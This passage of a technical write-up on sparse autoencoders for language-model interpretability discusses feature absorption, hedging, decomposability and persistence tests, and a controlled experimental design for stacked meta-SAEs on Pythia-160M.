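The average effective number falls from 2.4 to 2.0, even though the dog latent becomes less atomic. A hole can also raise the effective number. If the animal latent's shares were 70 percent dog and 10 percent for each of the others, its effective number would be 2.6 before absorption and 3.0 after it, because absorption would remove the dominant concept.

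Peng and colleagues measured a similar hole in a latent for text beginning with "a" by recording how often it fired on each of four two-letter prefixes as the SAE grew. The last column is the effective number these rates would give if all four prefixes were equally common and the latent fired equally strongly on each.

| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
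| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% | 4.0 |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% | 3.4 |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% | 4.0 |

At width 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on 78 to 89 percent of their own cases, and each latent's direction also contained part of the general "a" direction. At the largest width, the general latent was nearly complete again, alongside the specific ones.

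Peng and colleagues used 32 active latents at the two smaller SAE widths and 128 at the largest. When they raised the smaller SAEs to 128, the dip disappeared. They suggest that too few active latents may be the main cause of splitting.

Chanin and colleagues' results suggest that L0 also matters. In their low-L0 SAEs, first-letter latents had high precision, firing mostly on the right letter, but low recall, missing many words starting with that letter. Top-activating examples reflect precision but not recall, so a sparser second level could have cleaner lists of top examples because its latents skip more cases. The two studies' results conflict on width, since Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs. They compared widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 on individual words in a language model, so the return of the general latent may depend on a larger width, more active latents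 or the type of activation.

Absorption can also be partial. In a toy model where Chanin and colleagues let the general feature's strength vary, the general latent's activation was 1.00 when that feature occurred alone but only 0.22 when the specific feature was also present. In the animal example, dogs would disappear from the list of top-activating examples, but a count over the full activation range would still include them.

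A good second level may correct absorption and score worse as a result. If the dog latent's direction contains "animal", a meta-SAE can separate that part out, and its "animal" latent will fire on dogs under the weighted-sum rule. This raises the effective number from 3.0 to 3.8, even though the level-2 latent represents animals more faithfully. Chanin and colleagues name meta-SAEs as a promising way to reduce absorption.

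A list of a latent's top-activating inputs can't reveal a hole where the latent doesn't fire at all, because the missing inputs never appear on the list. To find such a hole, the researcher has to start from inputs that show the general concept and look for those where a more specific latent fires but the general one doesn't. A case such as "short" differs from a clean split. In another SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. A probe that used both latents identified the letter much better than a probe with only one, so neither the capitalized nor the lowercase words were hidden.

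### Mixed directions in narrow dictionaries

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that when an SAE has too few latents to give every feature its own, its latents mix in parts of correlated features that have no latent. They call this hedging. Unlike absorption, which comes from the pressure for sparsity, hedging comes from minimizing reconstruction error, because reproducing two features imperfectly can give a lower error than reproducing one perfectly and omitting the other.

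In one toy experiment, an SAE had a single latent for two features. The first was present on 25 percent of inputs. The second was present on 20 percent of those inputs and never without the first. The latent's direction contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first.

The latent mixes the two features because this lowers its squared error. On inputs where the first feature is present, a latent that represented only that feature would miss the second 20 percent of the time, for an average squared error of 0.20. Mixing in 0.24 of the second feature for every 1 of the first lowers the error to 0.15. The mixing does not make the latent fire more often, so a stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent it.

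This mixture can make a broad latent look as if it responds to one concept. Suppose the first feature is "animal", the second is "dog", and the other animals are equal numbers of cats, horses and birds with no features of their own. The latent's activation is 1.20 on dogs and 0.97 on the rest. If there are enough dogs to fill the list of top-activating examples, they are all dogs, and the effective number is 1.0 on that list but 4.0 over the full activation range. A gap between the two numbers is a sign of this mixture, although partial absorption can also produce one.

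Hedging takes other forms when the features can occur separately. If they tend to occur together, the latent may respond to both, which raises the concept count, though a strong enough sparsity penalty can prevent this. If they tend to occur apart, the latent has a negative component of the missing feature. Inputs with both features then activate the latent less and may drop out of its top-activating examples.

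Peng and colleagues give an example of unwanted mixing in a real SAE. In their SAE with 4,096 latents, one latent fired on the word "transform", the Transformers film franchise, electrical transformers and geometric transformations. In their SAE with 131,072 latents, separate latents covered these meanings. The latent looked more mixed in the smaller SAE, as one would expect.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs, added 64 latents to each, and continued training. They also continued training the original SAEs without the new latents. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should move along the new latent's direction. They measured this movement and subtracted the movement expected along 64 random directions.

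On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse at widths of 4,096 and below, and still above zero at 65,536. L0 had only a minor effect. The GPT-2 meta-SAE has 2,304 latents, which is in the range where hedging is worst for ordinary SAEs. This result may not carry over, because the meta-SAE was trained on decoder directions instead of activations. But a single-level SAE of the same width would probably show hedging, so a comparison between the two would also reflect any difference in hedging.

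Matryoshka SAEs are also prone to hedging, because their first group of latents behaves like a very narrow SAE. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso find that these SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. Later groups may look cleaner partly because the early ones contain mixed directions.

### Lost concepts and silent latents

A level that reconstructs poorly can look concentrated because it has lost concepts. The earlier latent with 80 percent of its activation on dogs and the rest spread over 20 other concepts had an effective number of 3.0. If those 20 concepts are rare and level 2 reproduces only the response to dogs, the corresponding level-2 latent has an effective number of 1.0. But level 2 has not separated the rare concepts from dogs, because none of its latents represents them.

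Peng and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that an SAE with fewer latents than the model has features will recover the most frequent features if it is trained well and has a suitable L0. Frequent concepts are more likely to have a label, so the concepts a small SAE keeps are easier to label. This may not hold for a meta-SAE, which tends to keep the parts that many latents share, because those parts are not necessarily the most common in text.

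Reconstruction error on inputs that contain the missing concepts shows whether level 2 has separated them into other latents or lost them. The reconstruction stays accurate if other latents fire for those concepts, but the error rises if the concepts are lost, as it did for the smallest GPT-2 SAE on "make sure".

Latents that never fire on the evaluation data also distort the comparison, because they have no concept shares and drop out of the average. Suppose level 1 has 600 latents with an effective number of 1.2 and 400 with an effective number of 4. Level 2 has the same mixture, but half of its broader latents never fire. The share of measured latents below 1.5 rises from 60 to 75 percent, even though the remaining latents are no more atomic. If latents with an effective number of 1.2 never fired instead, the share would fall.

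Some silent latents are dead, meaning they stopped firing during training. Others represent concepts that don't appear in the evaluation data. Peng and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not fired in the last 512 training batches, or about a million embeddings. By that definition, a latent that fires once in 500,000 inputs would not count as dead, but it would still be silent in most evaluation samples.

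Training settings also affect how many latents die. For their widest SAE on Google's embedding model, Peng and colleagues quadrupled the weight of the loss term that revives dead latents, because too many would otherwise have stayed dead. If levels differ in such settings, they may also differ in which latents remain active and get measured. A large difference between levels in the share of silent latents suggests that their averages describe different selections of latents.

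### A corpus with one dominant topic

If most of the evaluation data concern one topic, latents at every level will look more concentrated on it. A latent that fires equally readily on dogs, cats, horses and birds has an effective number of 4.0 on a balanced set of images. If 85 percent of the images show dogs and 5 percent show each of the other animals, its effective number falls to 1.8. A latent that fired at random would also get 1.8, so the lower number is not evidence that the latent is selective for dogs.

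An unbalanced corpus can also hide a real difference between levels. Suppose level 2 has a latent that fires only on dogs and cats. On the balanced images, its effective number is 2.0, half that of the level-1 latent. On the unbalanced images it is 1.2, so the gap between the levels shrinks from 2.0 to 0.6. A latent whose concept shares closely follow the shares in the corpus is a warning sign.

The training data also affect which latents an SAE learns. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of the same width and L0 on five mixtures of text. Between 26 and 59 percent of decoder directions had a close match in an SAE trained on another mixture. If a researcher trains level 2 on codes from a more specialised dataset than the one used for level 1, the level 2 latents may be narrower because of the data rather than the extra level.

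## Tests of whether a latent can be decomposed

A latent for "blue" and a latent for "blue square" can have the same effective number of concepts, so testing whether a latent is atomic requires looking for simpler parts. Researchers can look for these parts in the latent's decoder direction, in the inputs on which latents fire together, or in other SAEs trained on the same model.

### Rebuilding a direction from a few others

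If a latent is composite, a few simpler directions should add up to its decoder direction. For a direction $w$ of length 1 and a set of candidate directions $v_r$, the test measures

$$E(w) = \min_{m}\Big\|w - \sum_r m_r v_r\Big\|_2^2, \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ of the weights } m_r \text{ nonzero.}$$

An error of 0 means the candidates rebuild the direction exactly, and 1 means they don't help at all. If latents become more atomic with depth, the average error should rise from level to level. A meta-SAE learns its own candidates for this test, and the one for GPT-2 left about 45 percent of the variance unexplained.

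The result depends heavily on the candidates. The table uses the coloured shapes again and allows up to three candidates per direction.

| Direction | Candidates | Weights | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue square" | the six simple latents | positive | 0 |
| "blue square" | the other eight composites | positive | 0.42 |
| "blue square" | the other eight composites | positive or negative | 0 |
| "blue" | the other five simple latents | positive or negative | 1 |
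| "blue" | the nine composites | positive | 0.25 |

In the third row, "blue square" equals "blue circle" minus "red circle" plus "red square". These three latents are no simpler than "blue square", so the test should allow only positive weights, as a meta-SAE does. The second row shows the opposite mistake, where a composite latent looks fairly atomic when its real parts are not among the candidates.

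Adding "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle" gives a direction that is mostly blue, so even a simple latent like "blue" can be reconstructed from other latents with low error. A low error therefore shows that directions are related, but not which of them is simpler. Firing rates help identify the simpler one, because the parts of "blue square" each fire on more objects than it does, while the supposed parts of "blue" each fire on fewer.

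The number of candidates also matters, because some will point roughly the right way by chance. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, choosing four of 3,072 random directions, one at a time, explains about 6 percent of another random direction, and choosing four of 49,152 explains about 8 percent. Near-copies have a larger effect. A single candidate with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to a latent explains about 90 percent of it without decomposing anything. A narrow level will therefore look more atomic than a wide one if a researcher rebuilds each latent from others at the same level.

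Learned candidates can create the opposite bias, because a meta-SAE with 2,304 latents could nearly memorise a level of 3,072 directions and make that level look easy to decompose. To avoid both problems, a researcher can draw the same number of directions from each level, train meta-SAEs of the same width and L0 on them, and measure the error on held-out directions.

Even then, the error is hard to interpret without a baseline of random directions that go through the same training. Suppose the error rises from 0.45 at level 1 to 0.60 at level 2, while the error for matching random directions rises from 0.60 to 0.80. The error is 75 percent of the random baseline at both levels, so the rise is not evidence that level 2 latents are more atomic.

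The random directions should also have the same mean and covariance as the real ones. If all the decoder directions lay within 100 of the 768 dimensions, four directions chosen from 3,072 random ones in that smaller space would explain well over a third of any direction in it. Leask and colleagues report 55 percent for GPT-2, far more than random directions spread across all 768 dimensions would explain. But they report no baseline with matched mean and covariance, so it is unclear how much of this comes from shared parts and how much from the directions being concentrated in the same region.

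Peng and colleagues ran a version of the test between two SAEs of different widths. They took the mixed "transform" latent from their SAE with 4,096 latents and rebuilt its direction from the 131,072 directions of their widest SAE, adding the best-matching direction at each step and refitting all the weights. The squared error fell below 0.05 after 17 directions. The largest weights were 0.68 for the word "transform", 0.20 for the Transformers franchise, 0.17 for change in general and 0.16 for electrical transformers. The same procedure with random candidate directions would explain only about a tenth of the latent's direction in 17 steps, so chance does not account for the fit.

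The fit does not establish that the latent has 17 parts, or that the parts are atomic. The weights could be negative, and the method does not guarantee the shortest list of parts. The candidates came from the widest SAE, so the method treats that SAE's latents as indivisible. The parts of a latent's direction can also differ from what activates the latent. For example, many inputs that activated the "change" latent in the widest SAE did not activate the "transform" latent.

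### Latents that fire together

Co-occurrence tests use only whether each latent fires. The phi coefficient measures how much more often two latents fire together than they would by chance:

$$\varphi = \frac{N_{11}\,n - N_i N_j}{\sqrt{N_i(n-N_i)\,N_j(n-N_j)}}.$$

$n$ is the total number of tokens, $N_i$ and $N_j$ are the numbers of tokens on which each latent fires, and $N_{11}$ is the number on which both fire. Suppose that, out of 10,000 tokens, one latent fires on 100, another on 200, and both on 50. If the latents were independent, we would expect both to fire on only two tokens. Here φ is 0.34. φ is 0 for independent latents, 1 for latents that always fire together, and negative for latents that fire together less often than expected by chance.

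Levinson's main measure is mean |φ|, the average absolute value of φ over all pairs of latents. He reasons that latents that blend parts of the same features will tend to fire together, so separating the features should bring φ closer to zero.

The coloured shapes are a counterexample, because the less atomic dictionary gets the better (lower) mean |φ|. With six simple latents, "blue" and "square" are independent, but "blue" and "red" never fire together and have a φ of −0.5. Mean |φ| over all 15 pairs is 0.20. With nine composite latents, every pair has a φ of −0.125, so mean |φ| is 0.125.

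Absorption also improves the score. Suppose animals appear on 10 percent of inputs and dogs on 4 percent. The "animal" and "dog" latents have a φ of 0.61, but if "animal" stops firing on dogs, φ falls to −0.05. A fall in mean |φ| with depth could therefore mean that latents become more atomic, narrower or less complete. Atomic features can also have high φ because the things they represent occur together.

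### A penalty on decomposable directions

At its best setting on GPT-2 large, Levinson's penalty lowered mean |φ| by 7.5 percent and raised description scores by 7.6 percent, but it also raised the squared reconstruction error by 9.3 percent. Replacing activations with their reconstructions increased the model's prediction loss by 3.1 percent, compared with 2.5 percent without the penalty.

The average description score rose only slightly, by 0.0175 on a scale from −1 to 1, and barely more than half of the matched latents scored higher.

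The fall in mean |φ| may be smaller than the comparison with the baseline suggests. The baseline, an ordinary SAE, had a mean |φ| of 0.00227, which implies about 0.00210 for the penalised SAE. But Levinson also trained four independent ordinary SAEs, which averaged 0.00215 with a spread of only 0.00001. Compared with that average, the reduction is about 2 percent. He cites the small spread as evidence that the effect is not random variation, but does not explain why his baseline is so far above the four runs.

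His significance test does not settle this, because it treats about 209 million pairs of latents as independent observations. Each latent belongs to more than 20,000 pairs, and all the pairs come from one training run per setting. Several training runs with the penalty would be better evidence.

Levinson answers five alternative explanations, some more convincingly than others:

- **Better reconstruction.** Reconstruction got worse, so it cannot have raised the description scores.
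- **Dead latents.** Latents that never fire would lower mean |φ|, but the penalised SAE had none and the baseline had two.
- **Joint training itself.** Training both SAEs together without the penalty had no systematic effect, which is good evidence that the penalty matters. He adds that the effect grows steadily with the penalty's strength, but his own results contradict this. At strengths of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, with the other setting fixed, mean |φ| changed by −3.8, −7.5 and +2.8 percent.
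- **Firing rates.** He argues that φ corrects for how often latents fire. The correction is incomplete. Two latents that never fire together have a φ of about $-\sqrt{p_i p_j}$, where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are their firing rates. At the average rate in his SAE, this is −0.0031, which is larger in size than the mean |φ| he reports. If one of the latents splits into two equal halves, the size of φ between each half and the other latent falls by 29 percent. He does find that the two SAEs had similar distributions of firing rates and that the change came mostly from pairs with positive φ, so firing rates are probably not the main cause.
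- **Narrower latents.** He points to old latents that correspond to several distinct new ones, but narrowing can produce the same pattern.

The examples show specialisation, though some splits are less clean than he suggests. Two latents replaced the one for "too", and their φ coefficients with it were 0.710 ("too hot") and 0.799 ("me too").

These values limit how separate the new latents can be, because each new latent must fire on at least a φ² share of the old latent's firings. For "too", the minimum shares are 50 and 64 percent. These add up to 114 percent, so the two new latents must fire together on at least 14 percent of the old latent's firings.

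For "let", the three new latents covered suggestions ("let's go"), transitions ("let me now turn to") and permission. Their minimum shares are 48, 24 and 19 percent, so a clean split is possible. In the "cookies" example from Gemma 2 9B, the latent for baking and one of the latents for browser cookies must overlap on at least 31 percent of the old latent's firings, even though the word rarely has both meanings at once.

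The Gemma results are weaker overall, and Levinson calls them directional. The SAEs had not finished training, and changes in φ were small and inconsistent. Of six settings, only the one that had performed best on GPT-2 large clearly raised description scores, by 8.6 percent on about 1,000 random latents. In one encouraging case, "flash", a new latent for Adobe Flash software scored 0.725, compared with 0.602 for the original latent, though the new latent for flashes of light scored only 0.363.

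In a stack of SAEs, φ is more useful for comparing latents between levels than as an average within one level. If one level-1 latent has a high φ with several level-2 latents, it may split into them, which the researcher can check with the overlap bound and the reconstruction test.

### Atoms that every wide enough SAE should find

Peng and colleagues argue that there could be a fixed set of atomic features, with each SAE recovering part of it, even though SAEs learn a different dictionary at every width. If so, a latent that reappears in every wider SAE is more likely to be atomic than one that disappears.

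Their theory assumes that a model has M atomic features and represents each input exactly, as a weighted sum of the directions of at most K of them. By the uniqueness theorem, any other dictionary that also represents every input exactly needs at least K active latents for some inputs, and at least 2K if it has fewer than M latents in total. If it has M latents and never needs more than K active at once, it is the same dictionary, apart from the order of its latents.

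Peng and colleagues compare this to inventing words. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would also need a word like "nosidewalk", so they would need two words, just as they would with "tree" and "sidewalk".

The theorem requires every set of K atoms to occur together in the data, with strengths that vary freely. It also requires the directions to be distinct enough for the code to be recoverable from the sum. The nine coloured shapes break the first two conditions, because no object is both blue and red, and colour and shape always have equal strength. Nine composites can therefore describe every object with one active latent, while the simple features need two.

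Real SAEs are too small to hold every atom and never reconstruct perfectly. The recovery principle covers this case. It states that an SAE with m latents, trained close to the best possible loss, will recover atom i if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m).$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, $T(m)$ is the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. Wider SAEs leave out fewer atoms, so they should recover the same common atoms plus rarer ones. The proof assumes that the SAE's L0 equals K and that any two atoms occur separately often enough. Another theorem extends the result to general features that are active whenever a more specific one is.

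The theory predicts that SAEs share a core of latents, but it doesn't guarantee that the core is large. If the second most common atom is a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth, and so on, the number of guaranteed atoms grows with the square root of the SAE's width. For 4,096 latents, that is about 64, divided by a factor that depends on the unknown constant.

### Persistence across widths

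Peng and colleagues tested this with SAEs of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072, on embeddings from Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They matched directions one to one between SAEs, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and called a latent persistent if it had a match in every wider SAE. The table also gives the share of Gemini latents that had a match in an SAE of the same width trained with another random seed.

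| Width | L0 | Matched across seeds (Gemini) | Persistent (Gemini) | Persistent (Nemotron) | Persistent with L0 of 128 (Gemini, Nemotron) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% | 43.2%, 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% | 58.7%, 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% | 39.3%, 41.5% |

About 70 percent of the directions in the SAE of width 4,096 reappear in all five wider SAEs. Chance cannot explain this, because random directions in thousands of dimensions almost never have a cosine similarity of 0.7. If wider SAEs only replaced general latents with specific ones, far fewer directions should reappear.

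The share is lower at the other widths in the table. At 32,768, though, only 54.5 percent of Gemini latents have a match even in an SAE of the same width, so a persistence of 48.5 percent is close to the most one could expect. A researcher who tests persistence in a stack needs this seed comparison at every level to avoid mistaking unstable training for a lack of atomicity.

A cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 is also slightly too low for detecting composites. "Blue square" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with "blue", so a latent that mixes two atoms equally can count as a match for either one. Comparing activations is stricter here, because the activations of "blue square" and "blue" have a correlation of only 0.5 over the nine objects. When Peng and colleagues required an activation correlation of at least 0.7, persistence at width 4,096 was still above half, at 59.7 percent for Gemini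 and 66.4 percent for Nemotron.

In simulations with known atoms, no hierarchy, and the correct L0, 93.6 to 96.1 percent of latents persisted by activation, even with a threshold of 0.8. The lower figures for real embeddings could be due to composites, the wrong L0, or a model that the theory describes only approximately.

A latent that persists across SAE widths may still be composite. If two features always occur together in the training data, SAEs of every width may learn the same combination. Rare atoms may also be harder to recover, so a latent without a match at another width is not necessarily composite.

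### The return of general features

A general latent may disappear as an SAE grows and then come back. Peng and colleagues explain this by treating small SAEs' latents as "molecules", or mixtures of atoms. Suppose the atoms are "pet", "cat" and "dog":

- With one latent available, the best direction is mostly "pet", with a little "cat" and "dog". It fires on every pet.
- With two, the best directions are "pet and cat" and "pet and dog". No latent fires on every pet.
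- With three, each atom can have its own latent, and the general one returns.

The latent for text beginning with "a" followed this path and had holes at width 2,048. At that width, the latent for "ab" had a weight of 0.85 on the widest SAE's "ab" direction and 0.36 on its general "a" direction, much as the molecular account predicts.

On average, general categories also became easier to find in wider SAEs. Peng and colleagues looked for the single latent that best identified each category in hierarchies of word prefixes, places and living things. At every level of all three hierarchies, from continents to countries and from kingdoms to genera, accuracy was highest at one of the two largest widths.

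However, L0 had also risen, and general latents no longer disappeared and returned once the smaller SAEs had the same L0 as the largest. As with "blue square", a tight limit on active latents favours the mixture "pet and cat" even when the SAE has room for all three atoms. The return is therefore better evidence about L0 than about width. The matched comparison used widths of 512, 4,096, 32,768 and above, but not 2,048, where the earlier comparison had found the largest holes in the "a" latent.

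The same doubt applies to the similarity between the directions of related latents. Latents that share a part should point in partly the same direction. Among the latents for prefixes beginning with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 at width 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072. Shared parts moving into latents of their own could explain this drop, but so could the doubling of L0 between the two SAEs.

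### Using persistence on a stack

Peng and colleagues compare SAEs of different widths, all trained directly on a model's representations. None of their theorems covers an SAE trained on another SAE. A meta-SAE's inputs are a fixed list of decoder directions, and there is no reason to expect that list to contain every combination of atoms at freely varying strengths. Their experiments used embeddings of whole passages, and they leave activations from inside a language model to future work.

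If the theory is right, a wider flat SAE with a suitable L0 should separate composites without a stack, and would keep the specific latents alongside the general ones. That would be a reason to try a flat SAE first.

A researcher can still use the persistence test, by checking whether more level-2 than level-1 latents have matches in a series of wide flat SAEs. If they do, the second level has moved towards directions that SAEs find repeatedly. A meta-SAE's directions lie in the same space as a flat SAE's, so the researcher can match them directly. For a code-stacked SAE, the researcher first passes each level-2 decoder column through the level-1 decoder.

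That comparison needs latents with similar firing rates. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, Peng and colleagues found that a randomly chosen persistent latent fired more often than a non-persistent one in 80 to 92 percent of comparisons. Level-2 latents in a meta-SAE are usually broad, so they could persist more often just because they fire more often.

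## Controls, analysis and decision rules for the whole experiment

A small team can test the hypothesis on one small language model with a single GPU. Most of the work goes into the comparison SAEs, because a drop in the number of concepts means little unless the team knows how much the number would have dropped without stacking.

### One complete design

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-160M |
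| Model layer | Residual stream after layer 6 of 12 |
| Corpus | RedPajama web text: 500 million tokens for training, 500,000 others for evaluation |
| Level 1 | SAE with 49,152 latents and k = 32 |
| Level 2 | Meta-SAE with 12,288 latents, four for each level-1 direction |
| Level 3 | Meta-SAE with 3,072 latents, four for each level-2 direction |
| Activations at levels 2 and 3 | Weighted-sum rule, keeping the 32 largest values on each token |
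| Replication | Five complete runs, with new seeds at every level |

Pythia-160M is a small open language model whose activations have 768 numbers. Its residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on this model with the same level-1 width, k and corpus in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), so the team can check its first results against theirs. A middle layer is a safe choice because *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that training runs agree less in the early layers and in the last layer.

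The stack uses meta-SAEs because they can separate features that level 1 has merged. They also need far fewer weights at these widths, with 19 million for the level-2 meta-SAE compared with 1.2 billion for a code-stacked SAE.

If 32 level-1 latents are active and each latent splits into four at the next level, one token could activate up to 128 latents at level 2 and 512 at level 3, a sixth of the latents at that level. Keeping only the 32 largest values at each level gives every level the same L0. The team should report what share of the total activation those 32 values retain.

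The team fixes two main measures before it trains anything:

- **Concentration** is the median effective number of concepts, computed from each latent's 50 top-activating examples. A language model labels every evaluation token once, in context, with one of 2,000 listed concepts. A set of 100 broader categories and the tokens themselves serve as the coarser and finer labels. An average level-1 latent fires about 325 times in the evaluation data, which is enough for a list of 50.
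- **Decomposability** is an error ratio. The team trains a small meta-SAE on 2,000 directions from a level, measures its error on 500 others, and divides by the error for random directions with the same mean and covariance. A higher ratio means that the latents are harder to decompose.

Choosing measures after seeing the data would make a favourable result easy to find. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared four variants of one SAE design using dozens of quality scores. Different scores gave almost unrelated rankings of the variants, with a rank correlation of 0.08.

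Each run needs eight SAEs trained on large amounts of data: level 1 and two flat controls, the same three for a random model, and two for a shuffling test. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU to train an SAE on 500 million tokens. At that rate, the forty SAEs in five runs would take 20 days, but their SAE had 4.5 times as many weights as the level 1 SAE here.

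### Flat controls and firing rates

The flat controls for levels 2 and 3 are ordinary SAEs with 12,288 and 3,072 latents and k = 32, trained on the model's own activations. Level 1 is already a flat SAE, so it needs no control. The controls show how much of any trend comes from width and L0.

The value of k may distort what both kinds of SAE learn, since *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features. The team can repeat one run with k = 64 throughout to see whether the difference between the stack and the controls remains.

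To check for lost concepts, the team counts how many of the 2,000 listed concepts are the top concept of at least one latent. Level 3 should cover about as many as its flat control.

Two SAEs with equal width and L0 have the same average firing rate, here 32/3,072 or about 1 percent, but individual latents' rates can still differ widely. Suppose every latent in the flat control fires on about 1 percent of tokens, while half the level 3 latents fire on 2 percent and the other half on 0.08 percent. A list of a latent's 50 strongest firings then covers the top 0.5 percent of firings for a common latent but the top 12.5 percent for a rare one, which can make the rare latent look more mixed. The team therefore sorts latents from both SAEs into bins by firing rate and compares equal numbers from each bin.

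If the stack really splits a "cookies" latent into one for baked cookies and one for browser cookies, the lower firing rates of the new latents are part of the effect, and matching on firing rate hides some of it. The team should report both matched and unmatched results, but use only the unmatched ones to judge the claim that deeper latents are narrower.

### Shuffled codes and random directions

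Shuffling tests whether a second level learns anything from which latents fire together. This test needs a code-stacked SAE, so the team trains one with 3,072 latents and k = 16 on the codes of the flat SAE with 12,288 latents. The team then randomly reorders the flat SAE's activations across the training tokens, separately for each latent. Each latent keeps its firing rate and range of activations, but which latents fire together is now random. The team trains another second level on the shuffled codes and evaluates both second levels on real codes.

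The SAE trained on shuffled codes has no real combinations to learn, so it minimizes its loss mostly by copying frequent latents. Those copies are as concentrated as the originals. If the latents of the SAE trained on real codes are no more concentrated than these copies, their concentration came from the level below.

For the meta-SAEs, the team can get a similar control without any training by randomly reassigning the meta-codes among the level-1 latents. Each level-2 latent keeps the same number and strength of connections, but its sources are unrelated. With 16 sources on average, it should look very mixed, though it can still look single-concept if one source has much higher activations than the rest. The real level 2 has to look more concentrated than this scrambled version.

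Random decoder directions are a harder test for the whole method. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. These SAEs averaged 88 percent accuracy in a detection test, while fully trained ones averaged 90 percent. They also explained 79 percent of the variance in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, compared with 85 percent for fully trained SAEs.

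The encoders in this experiment could still learn when each latent should fire, so the result does not show that the latents were meaningless. When the researchers fixed the encoder at random values instead, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7. But the experiment shows that a stack could get the best possible result on both main measures with directions that are mostly noise. Random directions share no parts, so they are as hard to decompose as the random baseline, and their latents may still respond to clear concepts.

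Two checks close this gap. The meta-SAEs should reconstruct the directions below them much better than meta-SAEs with frozen random directions do. The learned latents should also reappear in other runs, which random directions almost never would.

### A model that has learned nothing

The random-model control replaces every weight in Pythia-160M with random noise and repeats the stack and its flat controls. Heap and colleagues found that drawing the new weights to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix gave results closer to the trained model's than using Pythia's weights from before training did, so matching is the stricter control.

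In one study, automated description scores were often similar for SAEs fitted to trained models and to models with random weights. Random versions of the smallest model (70 million parameters) scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed in larger models. Scores fell to about chance only when each token received a new random vector every time it appeared. A random network still gives the same word a similar starting vector each time, so an SAE can devote a latent to that word even though the network has learned nothing about it.

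Their other measure, the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, is closer to the one used here. Entropy tended to be lower in the random models than in the trained one, so the random models' latents looked more concentrated. In the trained model, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if latents there represent ideas that many words can express. A low effective number with tokens as labels is therefore poor evidence that a latent represents something the model has learned.

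The key comparison is between the effect of stacking in the trained model and its effect in the random model. If stacking lowers the effective number by 0.4 more than the flat controls do in both models, the effect comes from the text or the stacking procedure. If the trained model shows this effect and the random model shows none, the trained weights are responsible.

### Data with known atoms

No one knows the true features of a language model, but a researcher can create artificial activations from a known list of features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard set of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at once. Of these, 10,880 form 128 trees, in which a child such as "golden retriever" can be active only with its parent, "dog", and never with a sibling. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend an SAE with a width of 4,096, which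 takes 15 to 20 minutes to train on an H100 GPU. A scaled-down stack would use widths of 4,096, 1,024 and 256.

The team should first test its measures on an SAE whose decoder directions are the true features. This SAE must score highly on any good measure. Chanin ran such a check on a published score for how well an SAE can remove an unwanted association from a classifier. At the standard setting, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of 35 trained ones.

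The next step is to build a level 1 that is wrong in a known way. Take 1,024 parent features with four children each, and give level 1 one latent for every parent and child combined, such as "dog plus golden retriever". This makes 4,096 composite latents, each with direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$. A level 2 with 1,024 latents then has room for one latent per parent. If all the true directions are perpendicular, the lowest error comes from pointing each of these latents along

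$$p + \tfrac{1}{4}(c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4).$$

This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the true parent and explains 62.5 percent of the variance in the four composites. So even under ideal conditions, level 2 recovers the parents only approximately and loses the distinctions between their children. Its latents are closer to atomic and much broader than those at level 1.

Finally, the team trains the full stack on the artificial data and checks whether latents that look more atomic lie closer to single true features. Level 1 may already have missed most of the true features. On a simpler artificial dataset, Korznikov and colleagues gave four types of SAE the correct width and L0. When some features were much more common than others, three types recovered 7 to 9 percent of the features, while TopK recovered 43 percent. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, so good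 reconstruction did not show that they had found the right features.

If a stack fails on this data, we have little reason to trust it on a language model. Success is weaker evidence, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that every feature is a linear direction and acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly those features are correlated.

### Why one trained stack is one observation

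The 3,072 latents at level 3 are not independent samples, because they all come from one training run and another run would produce a different set.

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one component of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order for both and changed only the random initial weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same latent in the other SAE, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30 percent were shared.

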